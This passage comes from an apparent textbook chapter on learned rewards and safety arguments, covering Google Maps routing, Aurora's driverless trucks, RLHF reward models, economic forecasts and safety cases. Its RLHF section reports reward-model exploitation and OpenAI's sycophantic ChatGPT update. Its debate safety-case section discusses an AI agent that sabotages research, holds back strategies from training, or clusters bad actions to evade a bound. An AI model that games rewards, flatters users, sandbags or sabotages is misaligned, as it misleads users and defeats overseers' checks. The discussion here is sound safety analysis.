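The richer reward adds four to five percentage points under every behavioural model, while the three models with noise differ by less than half a point. The team's method treats the next few turns as noisy and assumes the best route after that. It did best with a horizon of ten turns, perhaps because people plan carefully only for the near future.

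Worldwide, the share of exact matches for driving rose from 42.8% with the hand-tuned planner to 49.6%. The paper reports this as a 15.9% improvement, which is a relative gain. The 24.1% gain it reports for two-wheelers, from 44.8% to 55.6%, is also relative and covers only the nine cities. Exact match is a strict test because the average drive covers about 100 road segments and one different side street counts as a failure.

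Theory helped with the planning step. A maximum entropy learner adds up exp(reward) over every possible route to the destination, including endless detours. Suppose every junction offers two onward links and each link costs c. There are then 2ⁿ routes of n links, each with weight e^(−cn), so together they contribute

(2e^(−c))ⁿ.

This shrinks as routes get longer only if c is above ln 2, or about 0.69. If c is below that, the sum is infinite and the calculation does not converge. Barnes and colleagues prove a general version using a matrix that contains exp(reward) for each link and leaves out the destination. The training loss is finite if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is below 1 and infinite if it is above 1.

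They also prove that the error after k rounds of planning shrinks in proportion to rᵏ, where r is the full matrix's second-largest eigenvalue divided by its largest. If r is 0.9, cutting the error by a factor of 1,000 takes about 66 rounds, and if r is 0.99, it takes about 690. The first result explained why the training loss sometimes jumped when rewards came close to zero. The team managed the problem by choosing starting values and learning rates carefully, and their own method avoids it because its noisy phase has a fixed length.

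These theorems concern the computation. They don't bound the distance between the learned reward and what drivers want. The team did not use a sample-size bound to decide how many trips to collect. The team's evidence is the match rate on new trips, which measures how well the reward predicts routes.

A reward can predict routes well without describing preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the learner gave the gated segment a large bonus. The bonus offsets the map error rather than reflecting a preference for that segment. If someone later corrected the map without retraining, the planner might send too many people that way. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that some learned rewards will not reflect users' true preferences.

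Even as a prediction, how good the result is depends on its use. In the nine cities, the match rate rose from 45.5% with the linear reward to 49.3% when the team's method was given only the per-link adjustments, but log loss rose from 3.9 to 26.7. The best-scoring route matched the driver's more often, while the probabilities assigned to what drivers did became much less accurate. Google needs only the best route, but a city that used the same model to predict how traffic would spread over several roads would need accurate probabilities.

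Rewards learned in one region also worked less well in others, and a new road has no trips from which to learn its adjustment. Outsiders cannot repeat the study because Google can't release the trip data for privacy reasons. In August 2026, Rawat and Rust still described the study as the largest published real-world application of IRL and repeated its original figures. This evidence may be enough for route suggestions, since drivers can usually ignore a suggestion they dislike.

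### Aurora's driverless trucks

Mistakes are far more dangerous in a driverless truck. Aurora, an American company, hauls freight in trucks that use partly learned rewards. Most of the public information about these trucks comes from Aurora, including an account in *AI Alignment* by one of the company's founders (Bagnell, 2024).

Many times a second, Aurora's system proposes a set of trajectories that the truck could physically drive, scores each one and follows the best. Aurora learns the scoring function, or reward, from expert drivers, using maximum entropy IRL and a related method, LEARCH, a version of the noise-free approach in the Google Maps table. Training adjusts the reward to make the experts' driving as probable as possible among the proposed trajectories.

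This makes the choice of proposals important. A human driver chooses from everything the truck can do, while the learner compares the driver's choice only with the proposals. If the proposals leave out the best way to avoid a pedestrian, the truck cannot take it, even if its reward is accurate.

Aurora does not assume that its experts are always right. Bagnell notes that demonstrations may be missing for very rare events, such as a car coming the wrong way on a motorway, and that experts may make mistakes in such situations because they have never faced them. Ordinary driving also includes bad habits. Urmson (2024), in *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, gives the example of people rolling through stop signs, which a system that only imitated them would learn to do.

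Engineers therefore write some rules by hand, which Aurora calls invariants. The truck must stop at red lights, must not leave the roadway, and must not avoid one collision by causing another. For rare situations that need more judgement, annotators review virtual tests and mark the behaviour they prefer, and the learner fits the reward to those preferences as well.

Aurora writes down the limits it can state and learns everything else from demonstrations. Urmson, its chief executive, argues that no simple rule covers a lane change into a small gap, where the right choice may depend on whether another driver is slowing down to make room. Constraint learning would infer the limits from what drivers avoid. Writing them down prevents some of the errors that inferred constraints can contain, but a written rule still depends on perception. Bagnell points out that a rule against leaving the roadway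 is useless unless the system can tell where the roadway is.

Aurora took a model of choice and a training objective from theory. Bagnell cites no bound on the error in the learned reward. The company relies on a safety case to justify removing the human driver. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes this as a logical argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. The main claim, that the trucks are acceptably safe on public roads, breaks down into smaller claims that engineers can support with tests and analysis. Trucks with a supervising driver need a different safety case from trucks without one.

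The safety case applies only to stated operating conditions. At launch, these covered sustained winds of up to 25 miles an hour and gusts of up to 35. Aurora kept the trucks off icy roads because its system was not designed for ice. This is a practical answer to the problem of changed dynamics, because Aurora doesn't have to prove that its rewards transfer to ice if the trucks never drive on it. It still has to recognise ice in time and find dangers that nobody has thought of, which it searches for with structured analysis, road and track tests, and simulation.

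Some tests compare the system's plans with those of expert drivers, for example when each would begin a right turn. Others use thousands of variations on crash types from a federal list. The company also recreated fatal heavy-truck crashes that happened on its Dallas–Houston route between 2018 and 2022. In 29 of them, its system could have been driving the vehicle that started the crash, and the company concluded that the system would have prevented all 29.

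That is a good result, but 29 cases is a small sample. Even if the cases were chosen at random and the simulator were perfect, 29 successes out of 29 would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of almost 10% in such situations. The crashes also began with human mistakes, so they provide little information about mistakes that only the automated system would make.

Aurora began driverless commercial service in 2025. Its trucks had covered more than 250,000 driverless miles by January 2026, according to its *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026), and 440,000 by June, according to Paxton's *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (2026). Some of the driverless trucks carried an observer whom a partner had requested. Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) said that a new fleet would allow the trucks to run without one. In its second-quarter results, Aurora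 (2026) announced that it had deployed this fleet with nobody behind the wheel, and reported no collisions attributed to its system.

A collision that the company attributes to another driver would not count against this record. Even with no collisions at all, 440,000 miles would show with 95% confidence only that the collision rate is below about one in 147,000 miles. Fatal crashes involving large trucks in the United States are much rarer, at very roughly 1.5 per 100 million truck miles. Showing a lower rate from road driving alone would take about 200 million miles without a fatal crash. For now, claims about fatal crashes therefore have to rest mainly on simulation and engineering analysis.

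FreightWaves' *Aurora unveils safety blueprint ahead of driverless truck debut* reports that the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Aurora's safety management system before the launch. In 2026, Edge Case, a company that assesses autonomous systems, spent three months reviewing Aurora's safety case. It examined the structure of the whole argument, checked a sample of the claims, and concluded that the case was well structured and that evidence supported the claims.

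Aurora commissioned this review, and its chief executive sits on Edge Case's board, although Edge Case says he does not influence its reports. The announcement doesn't mention checking whether the learned rewards match what good drivers care about. Such a check may be unnecessary if other evidence shows that the truck behaves safely, but then the safety case rests on that evidence rather than on IRL theory.

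New roads will test the system further. Urmson expects it to carry over to other states because most traffic rules are the same across the country. Popa (2026) reports in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that in August 2026 Aurora and its competitor Kodiak received California's first permits to test autonomous trucks. The permits came days after the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, sued to repeal the rules that allow them.

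### Language models trained on comparisons

The most widespread use of learned rewards is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fit a reward model to people's choices between answers, then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Bagnell traces the approach to earlier work on robots, in which a learner used preferences between paths over rough terrain.

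The usual choice model is named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. For answers A and B to a prompt x,

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x,B) − r(x,A))).

This is Boltzmann choice between two options with β = 1. If we add 10 points to the score of every answer to one prompt, no probability changes, so we can't tell from the comparisons whether the model answers one prompt better than another.

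When a language model writes a single answer, the dynamics are known exactly, because each new word is added to the text before it. They become uncertain when the model holds a long conversation or operates other software, because the next state then depends on a person or a computer system. The choice model is doubtful even for a single answer, because raters may want different things and some are inconsistent in systematic ways, as the 2026 study by Ghafouri and colleagues found.

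Coverage is a problem even if every rater fits the model. The raters compare answers from an existing language model, and training then looks for answers that score higher than those. To limit how far it goes, developers commonly maximise

E[r(x,y)] − λ KL(π‖π₀),

where y is the answer, π is the model in training, π₀ is the model it started from, and KL measures how far apart their answers are. A larger λ keeps the model closer to answers like those the raters judged. A learned reward with a small average error can still mislead a planner that leaves the training data, and this penalty makes leaving expensive. It doesn't set a firm boundary, so a large enough error in r can still outweigh it.

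Early checks measured how well the reward model predicted people's choices. OpenAI reported in 2022 that the reward models for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with the raters who had supplied the training data on 72.4% of comparisons, and with new raters on 69.6%. The original raters agreed with one another on about 73%, so the reward models were nearly as good as another person at predicting a rater's choice. But the comparisons did not include answers that a language model had found by searching for a high score.

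Later in 2022, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI studied what such a search does. They used one large reward model in place of human judgement, which gave them a "true" reward to measure against, and trained smaller reward models on its choices. When they generated several answers and kept the one that a smaller model scored highest, the true reward followed the formula

d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL distance from the starting model, and α and β are constants fitted to the results (this β is not the rationality parameter). The true reward rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β), and then falls, even as the learned reward keeps rising. With people as the judges, developers don't know in advance where the peak is and have to keep collecting new judgements to find it.

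Developers had not solved this problem by 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its reasoning model R1 with fixed rules that rewarded correct answers in mathematics and programming, because the model could exploit a learned reward model during long training. It used preference-based rewards for general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage. It found that more steps could lead the model to exploit the reward. This resembles Aurora's approach of using written rules where someone can state what is correct and a learned reward for the rest.

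DeepSeek also took its helpfulness comparisons from another language model rather than from people. Such comparisons are cheap to collect, but the reward model learns to reproduce the language model's choices. Someone then has to show that those choices match what people want.

OpenAI's checks missed a problem in an April 2025 update to the model behind ChatGPT. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after the release. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI said the new reward had probably weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

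Before the release, automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and gave more weight to the positive results. User ratings had contributed to the flattery, so favourable reactions from users were poor evidence that the change was safe. OpenAI then promised to test for flattery and to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release.

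Researchers have also made the tests of reward models harder. In *RewardBench 2*, which Saumya Malik and colleagues published in 2025, a reward model has to pick the best of four answers, and models scored about 20 points lower than on the earlier version. Scores on the new test predicted well how useful a reward model was for choosing among finished answers. They predicted less reliably how well it would work in training, where a reward model could do badly if it came from a different model family from the model it was training. Developers therefore can't judge the final system by its reward model's accuracy alone, and have to test the trained system too.

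### Economic forecasts

Rawat and Rust compare economists' use of inferred preferences to crash-testing a policy in a computer. The Danish car study by Gillingham and colleagues, for example, predicted that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol could make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide. Such forecasts can be tested directly only if a government adopts the policy. In a few well-known cases, researchers have compared them with what happened.

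In the early 1970s, Daniel McFadden and colleagues studied how people in the San Francisco area travelled to work before the BART railway was fully open. They used the same exponential choice formula as the Boltzmann model, with the value of each option a weighted sum of features such as cost and travel time. Nobody had yet commuted by BART, so they calculated its value from its own fares and times, using weights learned from choices between cars and buses. The forecast therefore assumed that a minute or a dollar would matter in the same way on the new railway. These are the shares that Kenneth Train gives in his textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*:

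| Way of getting to work | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% |
| Sharing a car | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% |

The official forecast for BART had been 15%, so McFadden's was far better, but it was also lucky. In his Nobel lecture in 2000, he acknowledged that the margin of error was too wide to expect such a close match. The model underestimated driving alone by four percentage points. It also originally treated walking to a BART station as a separate option, which the table leaves out, and predicted twelve times as many walkers as there were. According to Train, the main reason was that walking to a BART station was a different experience from walking to a bus stop. The model had no feature for this difference, so the error was a failure of realizability.

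Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin (2006) compared their model's predictions with the results of a randomised experiment. The Mexican government had begun to pay poor rural families whose children attended school, and it introduced the payments earlier in some randomly chosen villages than in others. Todd and Wolpin estimated a model of parents' decisions about school, work and having children. They excluded families already receiving the payments, so the model had to predict the effect of a subsidy that was absent from its data.

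They could do this because children who go to school give up wages. Suppose a family has an income of 100 and a child who could earn 30. It has 130 to spend if the child works and 100 if the child goes to school. A school subsidy of 20 raises the second total to 120. A family with an income of 120 and a child who could earn 10 faces the same two totals, 130 and 120, without a subsidy. Comparing families with different incomes and children's wages therefore gives information about how families would respond to a subsidy, provided that they value a peso of subsidy as much as a peso of wages.

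The predicted effects on school attendance broadly followed the experimental ones. Orazio Attanasio, Costas Meghir and Ana Santiago (2012) then used the experiment and a different model to test the assumption that a peso of grant has the same effect as a peso of children's wages. They found that the grant had a larger effect on school enrolment than an equal change in wages, so in their model a forecast based on wages alone would have been too low. One possible reason is that the programme paid the money to mothers. Together, the two studies suggest that a preference model can predict the general pattern of a response while getting an important part of its mechanism wrong.

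Robin Lumsdaine, James Stock and David Wise (1992) compared three models of retirement using records from a large American company. In 1982, the company offered many older employees a temporary bonus for retiring early. The three economists fitted each model to earlier retirements and used it to predict who would accept.

The simplest model is a probit, a statistical formula that does not fully represent a worker's planning. In the second, the option value model, workers compare retiring now with the best single retirement date they could fix today. In the third, a dynamic programming model, they also value the chance to change their minds later.

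The last two can give different results. Suppose retiring now is worth 10 points, retiring next year is worth 9, and staying longer is worth either 14 or 4, with equal chances. A worker who must fix a date today expects 9 points whether she plans to retire next year or later, so she retires now. A worker who can wait until next year to see what staying is worth will stay if it is worth 14 and retire if it is worth 4. Waiting is then worth (14 + 9)/2 = 11.5 points on average, so she keeps working.

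Both planning models predicted the response to the bonus considerably better than the probit. The dynamic programming model did no better than the option value model, even though it gives a more complete account of rational planning. A successful forecast therefore supports using a model for similar forecasts, but it may not show how people make decisions, and the inferred preferences depend on how they do.

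The planning models also persistently underpredicted how many people would retire at 65. In a 1996 follow-up, *Why Are Retirement Rates So High at Age 65?*, the same three economists found that financial explanations were insufficient and suggested that people were following custom. A learner that explained the peak only by preferences would have had to infer that people's desire for leisure rises suddenly when they turn 65.

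These famous cases probably give too favourable an impression, because accurate forecasts are easier to publish and more likely to be remembered. Suppose ten teams test wrong models, each with a one-in-five chance of coming close by luck. On average two will succeed, and if only those two publish, the literature will contain two successes and no failures. In the Mexican and retirement studies, the outcomes were also already on record when the researchers built their models. Leaving the relevant data out of the estimation stops researchers from fitting a model directly to the outcomes, but they may still favour, perhaps without noticing, the version that best matches those outcomes.

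## Which guarantees are worth claiming in a safety argument

A theorem bounds the probability of failure when its assumptions hold. People near a robot also face the risk that those assumptions are false, so a safety argument has to include that risk.

### The arithmetic of a conditional guarantee

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, work out the total for scientific reports on possible catastrophes. If X is the failure and A means that the argument for safety is sound, then

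P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A).

A report estimates only P(X | A), the probability of a catastrophe X if its argument A is sound. Suppose that estimate is one in a billion, but the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument is also one in a thousand, the overall chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Safety engineers do the same calculation. Bloomfield (2024) multiplies a target failure rate by the confidence in it, then adds the worst possible rate multiplied by the remaining doubt.

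Suppose a theorem limits a robot's chance of failure to δ = 0.001, and its designers are 80% confident in the theorem's assumptions. If they know nothing about what happens when the assumptions are false, they have to allow for the robot always failing then. The limit on the overall chance of failure is therefore 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 1, or about 20%. The table shows how much different improvements would lower it.

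| Improvement | Limit on the chance of failure |
|---|---|
| None | 20.08% |
| Cut δ to 0.000001 | 20.00% |
| Raise confidence in the assumptions to 95% | 5.10% |
| Limit failure to 5% when the assumptions are false | 1.08% |
| Make both of the last two improvements | 0.35% |

A smaller δ requires few extra samples, because sample sizes grow only with the logarithm of 1/δ, but here it achieves almost nothing. The 20% is an upper limit and probably far too pessimistic, since many false assumptions do no harm. In the simulations by Freedman and colleagues, the median loss from a wrong set of options was zero. But designers need evidence to use a lower figure.

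The 80% should be read as the probability that the Boltzmann-rational model is adequate. The probability that it is literally true is zero, because no courier is exactly Boltzmann-rational. Ord and colleagues call a model adequate if it predicts the relevant features as precisely as the task requires. Newton's mechanics is adequate for many purposes, but not for the orbits of electrons. In inverse learning, being almost correct is not enough to make a model adequate, because the misspecification theorems show that an almost correct model of behaviour can lead to a badly wrong reward. Designers can treat such a model as adequate only if the theorem limits the resulting error or they have other evidence that the error is harmless.

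The proof behind a guarantee may also contain mistakes. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would face retraction if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. If learning theory is similar, a δ of one in a million is much smaller than the chance of a serious error in the paper that proves the guarantee. Such errors do occur, as the missing square in the sample-size formula for CoCoRL, which builds a safe set from safe demonstrations, shows. Checking a proof by computer can remove most such mistakes, but it doesn't show that the courier behaves as the proof assumes.

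A second argument with different weaknesses can reduce the remaining risk. A 2008 safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, argued that any tiny black holes it made would quickly evaporate, and that even if they did not, the survival of dense stars under bombardment by cosmic rays showed that such black holes would grow too slowly to matter.

### Stronger assumptions and weaker credibility

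The designers could try to get a more useful guarantee by making stronger assumptions, but stronger assumptions make the conclusions less credible. The economist Charles Manski calls this tradeoff the law of decreasing credibility in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (2025).

The courier with the old habit illustrates this. She doesn't mind the grass, so her true lawn penalty g is 0, but she crosses the lawn on only 1 trip in 100. Different assumptions about her lead to different conclusions from the same trips:

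| Assumption about the courier | Values of g that fit |
|---|---|
| She loses at most 1.25 points a trip on average | 0 to about 140 |
| She loses at most 0.5 points a trip on average | About 0.8 to 57 |
| She is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 | About 5.3 |
| She is Boltzmann-rational with β = 5 | About 2.2 |
| She never makes a mistake | About 1.39 |

Only the weakest assumption allows the true value, and the range it leaves is too wide to be much use. In the fenced yard, where the only way to the door is across the grass, a robot that knew only that g was between 0 and 140 could lose up to 119 points by wrongly crossing, but at most 6.6 by wrongly staying at the depot. Manski favours choosing the action with the smallest worst-case regret in such cases. If the robot has to choose one action, this means staying at the depot, and the customer gets no parcel. Better data would help more than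 a stronger assumption, and in this yard the designers could ask the courier whether she minds crossing the grass.

Manski also criticises researchers who, when the evidence is weak, switch to estimating something else that they can estimate credibly. He compares this to looking for lost keys under a lamppost because the light is better there. Someone writing a safety argument could make the same mistake by relying on a convergence theorem. The theorem may be beyond doubt, but it is about when a computation converges, and the people in the yard need to know where the robot will go.

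### How a safety case uses a theorem

Aurora's safety case for its trucks divides one main claim into smaller claims that engineers can support with evidence. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have developed a strict version of this approach called Assurance 2.0, mainly for systems such as aircraft controls and nuclear plants. Their 2024 paper, *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, requires each claim to follow logically from the claims below it.

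A safety argument usually uses a proof as evidence in two steps. The first claim is the proven result, for example that under four assumptions the robot loses at most 0.1 points a trip compared with the courier. The second is about actual use, for example that the robot will do the job about as well as she does. To get from the first claim to the second, the designers also need to claim that the four assumptions hold in this yard, and to give evidence for each one.

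Reviewers record possible objections as defeaters, such as "the courier walks round the lawn out of habit". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that until someone resolves a defeater, every claim that depends on the disputed one counts as unsupported, including the top claim. Telling the courier that last summer's pit has gone might resolve the courier defeater. If it doesn't, the designers have to accept the doubt openly and show that it poses little risk, or support the top claim without relying on her preferences. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends that teams record their reasons and assumptions when they dismiss an objection, so that reviewers know when to reconsider it.

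Some teams also put numbers on their confidence. If a theorem needs four assumptions and the designers have 95% confidence in each, they can count on only 80% confidence that all four hold, because the four 5% doubts may add up. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend adding up doubts for general use, because this ignores the reasons for having several claims. The method still gives a safe lower limit on confidence when a theorem needs every one of its assumptions.

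Separate lines of evidence for the same claim can together give more confidence than either alone. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and a separate analysis of the code gives 90%. If the two methods fail independently, the remaining doubt is 5% × 10%, so confidence rises to 99.5%. But if the engineers are only 90% sure that the methods are independent and adequate, the combined confidence falls to 89.5%, less than testing alone seemed to provide. Designers who combine a theorem with simulator tests face this problem when both use the same estimate of the dynamics. *Defeater Cards* warns that people can also manipulate confidence figures to create an illusion of rigour.

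### A safety case built around a theorem

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline a case in which theory is the central evidence. They imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. Two AI systems train by debating questions, and a simulation of human judgement decides who wins. The case rests on four claims:

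- Training has reached an approximate equilibrium, where neither debater could gain much by changing its strategy.
- At any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
- Further training during use keeps the error rate low.
- The system cannot cause unacceptable harm at that error rate.

Mathematical proofs would support parts of the first two claims by showing that an equilibrium exists for systems with realistic computing power, and that the debate gives nearly the same answers as an exhaustive process that would take too much computation to run. Most of the rest needs empirical evidence. The developers would have to show that the agent is not holding back strategies to prevent training from reinforcing them, and Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. The developers would also need evidence about the human judges' errors.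 Random errors should average out during training, whether they are a judge's mistakes or a courier's slips, but systematic errors and habits would not.

The sketch leaves two evidence boxes blank. One should support the claim that holding back is the main way for training to miss the equilibrium. Buhl's team describes this claim as mostly a hunch. The other should show that small changes in the probabilities used in a debate do not change its outcome. The team concludes that the argument is not strong with current techniques. The blank boxes show which missing results would strengthen the case most.

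The fourth claim also shows how a simple calculation can depend on an unstated assumption. Suppose a project involves 1,000 actions, 0.1% of the agent's actions are bad on average, and sabotage takes ten bad actions. If bad actions are independent, the chance of ten or more in one project is about one in nine million. But an agent with the same average could take ten bad actions in one project out of ten and none in the others, which would let it sabotage one project in ten. Independence is hard to justify for a system that may be acting against its developers.

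*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that developers of advanced AI tend to write safety cases after building a system, to justify its release. Older industries use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. Doing the same for a learned reward would mean choosing demonstrations with the safety case in mind, and checking after release that the assumptions still hold.

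### Comparing the claims

The designers of a robot can choose between several kinds of claim, and some have assumptions that are much easier to check.

| Claim | What has to be true | What engineers can check |
|---|---|---|
| The learner has found the demonstrator's reward | The behavioural model, features, dynamics and discount factor are adequate, and the data rule out other rewards | How well the reward predicts behaviour, though many wrong rewards also predict it well |
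| The robot loses at most a stated amount of reward | The true reward is among those considered, and the dynamics and noise level are about right | The dynamics, and the noise level in tasks with a known reward |
| The robot stays within what safe demonstrators did | The demonstrators were safe, the features capture every hazard, and the limits have not changed | Incident records, and a search for missing hazards |
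| The robot fails on less than a stated share of trips | The test trips resemble real ones and fail independently, and someone notices failures | Test conditions, failure records and logs from use |
| A separate system stops the robot before it crosses a limit | The limit is right, the sensors and brakes work, and stopping is safe | Most of this, by direct tests |

Recovering the true reward is the hardest of these claims to support, because it requires all the assumptions to hold at once. If safety depends on the robot having learned what someone wants, the designers should look for a way to remove that dependence.

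A bound on performance loss is a more modest guarantee. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) estimates how much worse a policy might be than the best one. The method samples rewards according to how well they explain the demonstrations, calculates the policy's loss under each one, and sorts the losses. With 1,000 independent samples, the 961st loss in ascending order is, with 95% confidence, an upper limit on the loss for at least 95% of the plausible rewards. More samples improve the estimated limit, but they don't correct a wrong model of the demonstrator.

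In 200 simulated grids with optimal demonstrators, the limit averaged 0.94 after one demonstration and 0.13 after nine. It was at least as large as the true loss in 98% of cases. An earlier bound was 143 after one demonstration and 48 after nine, and it needed 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94. No policy in these grids could lose more than 10 points, so the earlier bound ruled out nothing after one demonstration or after nine.

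Brown and Niekum also tested a demonstrator who took a random action on 20% of steps. When the learner treated this demonstrator as nearly optimal, the bound was often below the true loss. The bound was accurate for a range of lower values of the rationality parameter β, but they left how to choose β for a particular person to future work. These bounds are well suited to comparing policies or deciding when to ask for more demonstrations. In a driving simulator, one demonstration was enough to rank a careful driver above one that ignored other cars and one that tried to hit them. To use the bound in a safety argument, designers would need separate evidence about β.

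A guarantee that a system stays within a set of safe demonstrations requires less knowledge of what people want. It is worth claiming where good incident records exist and engineers have searched thoroughly for hazards that the features leave out. The guarantee covers average costs, so the safety argument needs a separate limit for any single event that would be unacceptable.

### What test runs can show

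Suppose each trip fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n trips without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 trips without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.1% at 95% confidence.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that the 95% means the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5% if the true failure rate were above the limit. This is different from a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit, which would depend on what the engineers believed before the tests.

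The calculation needs no assumptions about the courier's reward, planning or discount factor. The 3,000 successful trips are equally good evidence that the robot can make such trips even if it learned from a bad model of her.

This method cannot establish very low failure rates. Passenger aircraft can have only about one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that showing this by testing alone would take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years. Regulators can approve aircraft because engineers already have good reasons to think the system contains few or no critical faults. If they are 95% sure that it contains none, n hours without a failure can support a prediction for roughly the next 10n hours. Proofs about the software contribute to this prior confidence. A learning theorem could too, if the designers had good evidence for its assumptions.

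Test trips may also fail together. If the 3,000 trips took place on only 30 days, and each day's weather determined whether that day's 100 trips all succeeded or all failed, there were only 30 independent tests. The limit then rises from 0.1% to about 10%. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, analyse reliability claims in which the chance of a failure may depend on whether the previous run failed.

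The main objection to a bound from tests is that it covers only the tested conditions. Suppose 2% of real trips happen in untested conditions, and nobody knows how the robot performs in them. The bound for all trips is then 0.98 × 0.1% + 2%, or about 2.1%. Even a million more trips in the tested conditions would not bring it below 2%.

Records from real use have a similar weakness, because an average can hide poor performance in rare scenes. Waymo's driverless taxis have had fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and no theorem about a learned reward could provide comparable evidence. But suppose construction closures make up one mile in 100,000, and a car crashes 100 times as often there as elsewhere. This would raise its overall crash rate by only about 0.1%.

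### Limits enforced while the system runs

A speed limiter or automatic brake can work regardless of what reward the robot has learned. It lowers the chance of failure when the learning assumptions are false, and lowering that chance made the biggest single difference in the first table.

Such a limit still relies on some facts about the world. A robot moving at speed v, with a reaction time t and braking deceleration a, needs a distance of

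vt + v²/(2a)

to stop. At 1.5 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 1.5 m/s², it stops in 1.05 metres. On ice, where the deceleration might be only 0.3 m/s², it needs 4.05 metres. A brake that engages 1.5 metres from the lawn would therefore keep the robot off the grass on a dry day but not on an icy one. The engineers can measure all three numbers in the yard, which they cannot do with a courier's preferences.

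A limit only prevents harms that someone has thought of and that the robot can sense. Stopping must also be safe, which is usually true in a yard but often not on a motorway. For hazards that meet these conditions, an enforced limit is usually a better basis for a safety claim than a learned reward.

### The dispute over provable safety

Some researchers want to prove much more. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, argues that above a certain level of risk or capability, developers should have to show with high confidence that their systems are safe. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification in the world model. Skalse and Abate, who proved the misspecification theorems,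 are co-authors.

Critics doubt that the world model can be good enough. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies to a model rather than to the physical world. He expects guarantees for AI systems acting in the world to cover only rough approximations of their behaviour over short periods.

Supporters can reply that a world model does not have to be exact, because it can allow a range of possibilities and the proof can cover all of them. But a wider range weakens the guarantee. If the robot slips on at most 1% of moves, the chance of any slip on a six-move trip is at most about 6%. If the model allows slips on up to 10% of moves, the limit rises to 47%. The robot can also stop when it sees an event that is impossible under the model, but this helps only if it detects the event in time.

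The specification may be the harder problem. Bloomfield and Rushby quote the computer scientist Cliff Jones, who pointed out that we can prove at most that "a program satisfies a formal specification". Whether the specification is useful is not a mathematical question. "Treat the customer as she would want" is much harder to specify formally than "never enter the lawn". If developers infer the customer rule from people's behaviour, a proof that the system follows it also depends on the assumptions of inverse learning.

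The supporters' case is strongest for machines that affect the world in a few measurable ways. A proof that railway signals never allow two trains onto the same section of track needs a good model of signals, trains and brakes, which engineers can build and test. The critics are more convincing about chatbots. A proof that a chatbot never harms its users would need a model of how people respond to what they read, and nobody has one that is accurate enough.

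### A specimen claim

For the delivery robot, the designers could claim with 95% confidence that, on dry days in the yard as mapped, the robot enters the lawn on fewer than 1 trip in 1,000. Their evidence is 3,000 test trips in which the robot never entered the lawn. The table lists the assumptions behind the claim.

| Assumption | Check before use | Monitor during use |
|---|---|---|
| The ground is dry | Measure the robot's grip on the test days | Keep the robot at the depot if a thermometer or wheel sensor indicates ice or rain |
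| The yard matches the map | Survey the paths | Compare camera images with the map every morning |
| Test trips resemble real ones | Take parcel weights and delivery times from past orders | Look for new orders outside the tested range |
| Trips fail independently | Spread the tests over many days and several robots | Look for clusters of near misses |
| The robot records every step onto the lawn | Drive it onto the grass deliberately | Repeat this test every week |
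| The software is the version tested | Compare the two versions | Start a new count of test trips after every update |

If a monitor finds a problem, the robot stays at the depot and a person delivers the parcel.

The monitors can fail too. Suppose they miss ice or rain on 1% of all trips, and the designers assume the worst about those trips. The limit for all trips is then 0.99 × 0.1% + 1%, or about 1.1%. Doubling the number of test trips to 6,000 would reduce it only to 1.05%, while halving the number of missed cases would reduce it to 0.6%, so the designers should work on the ice sensor next.

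The safety argument could also include one claim from learning theory, that the robot does as well as the courier if she cares only about the number of moves and the steps onto the grass. Trip records can confirm that the robot matches her on both, but the claim has to state the condition because she may also care about something else, such as avoiding a sleeping dog.

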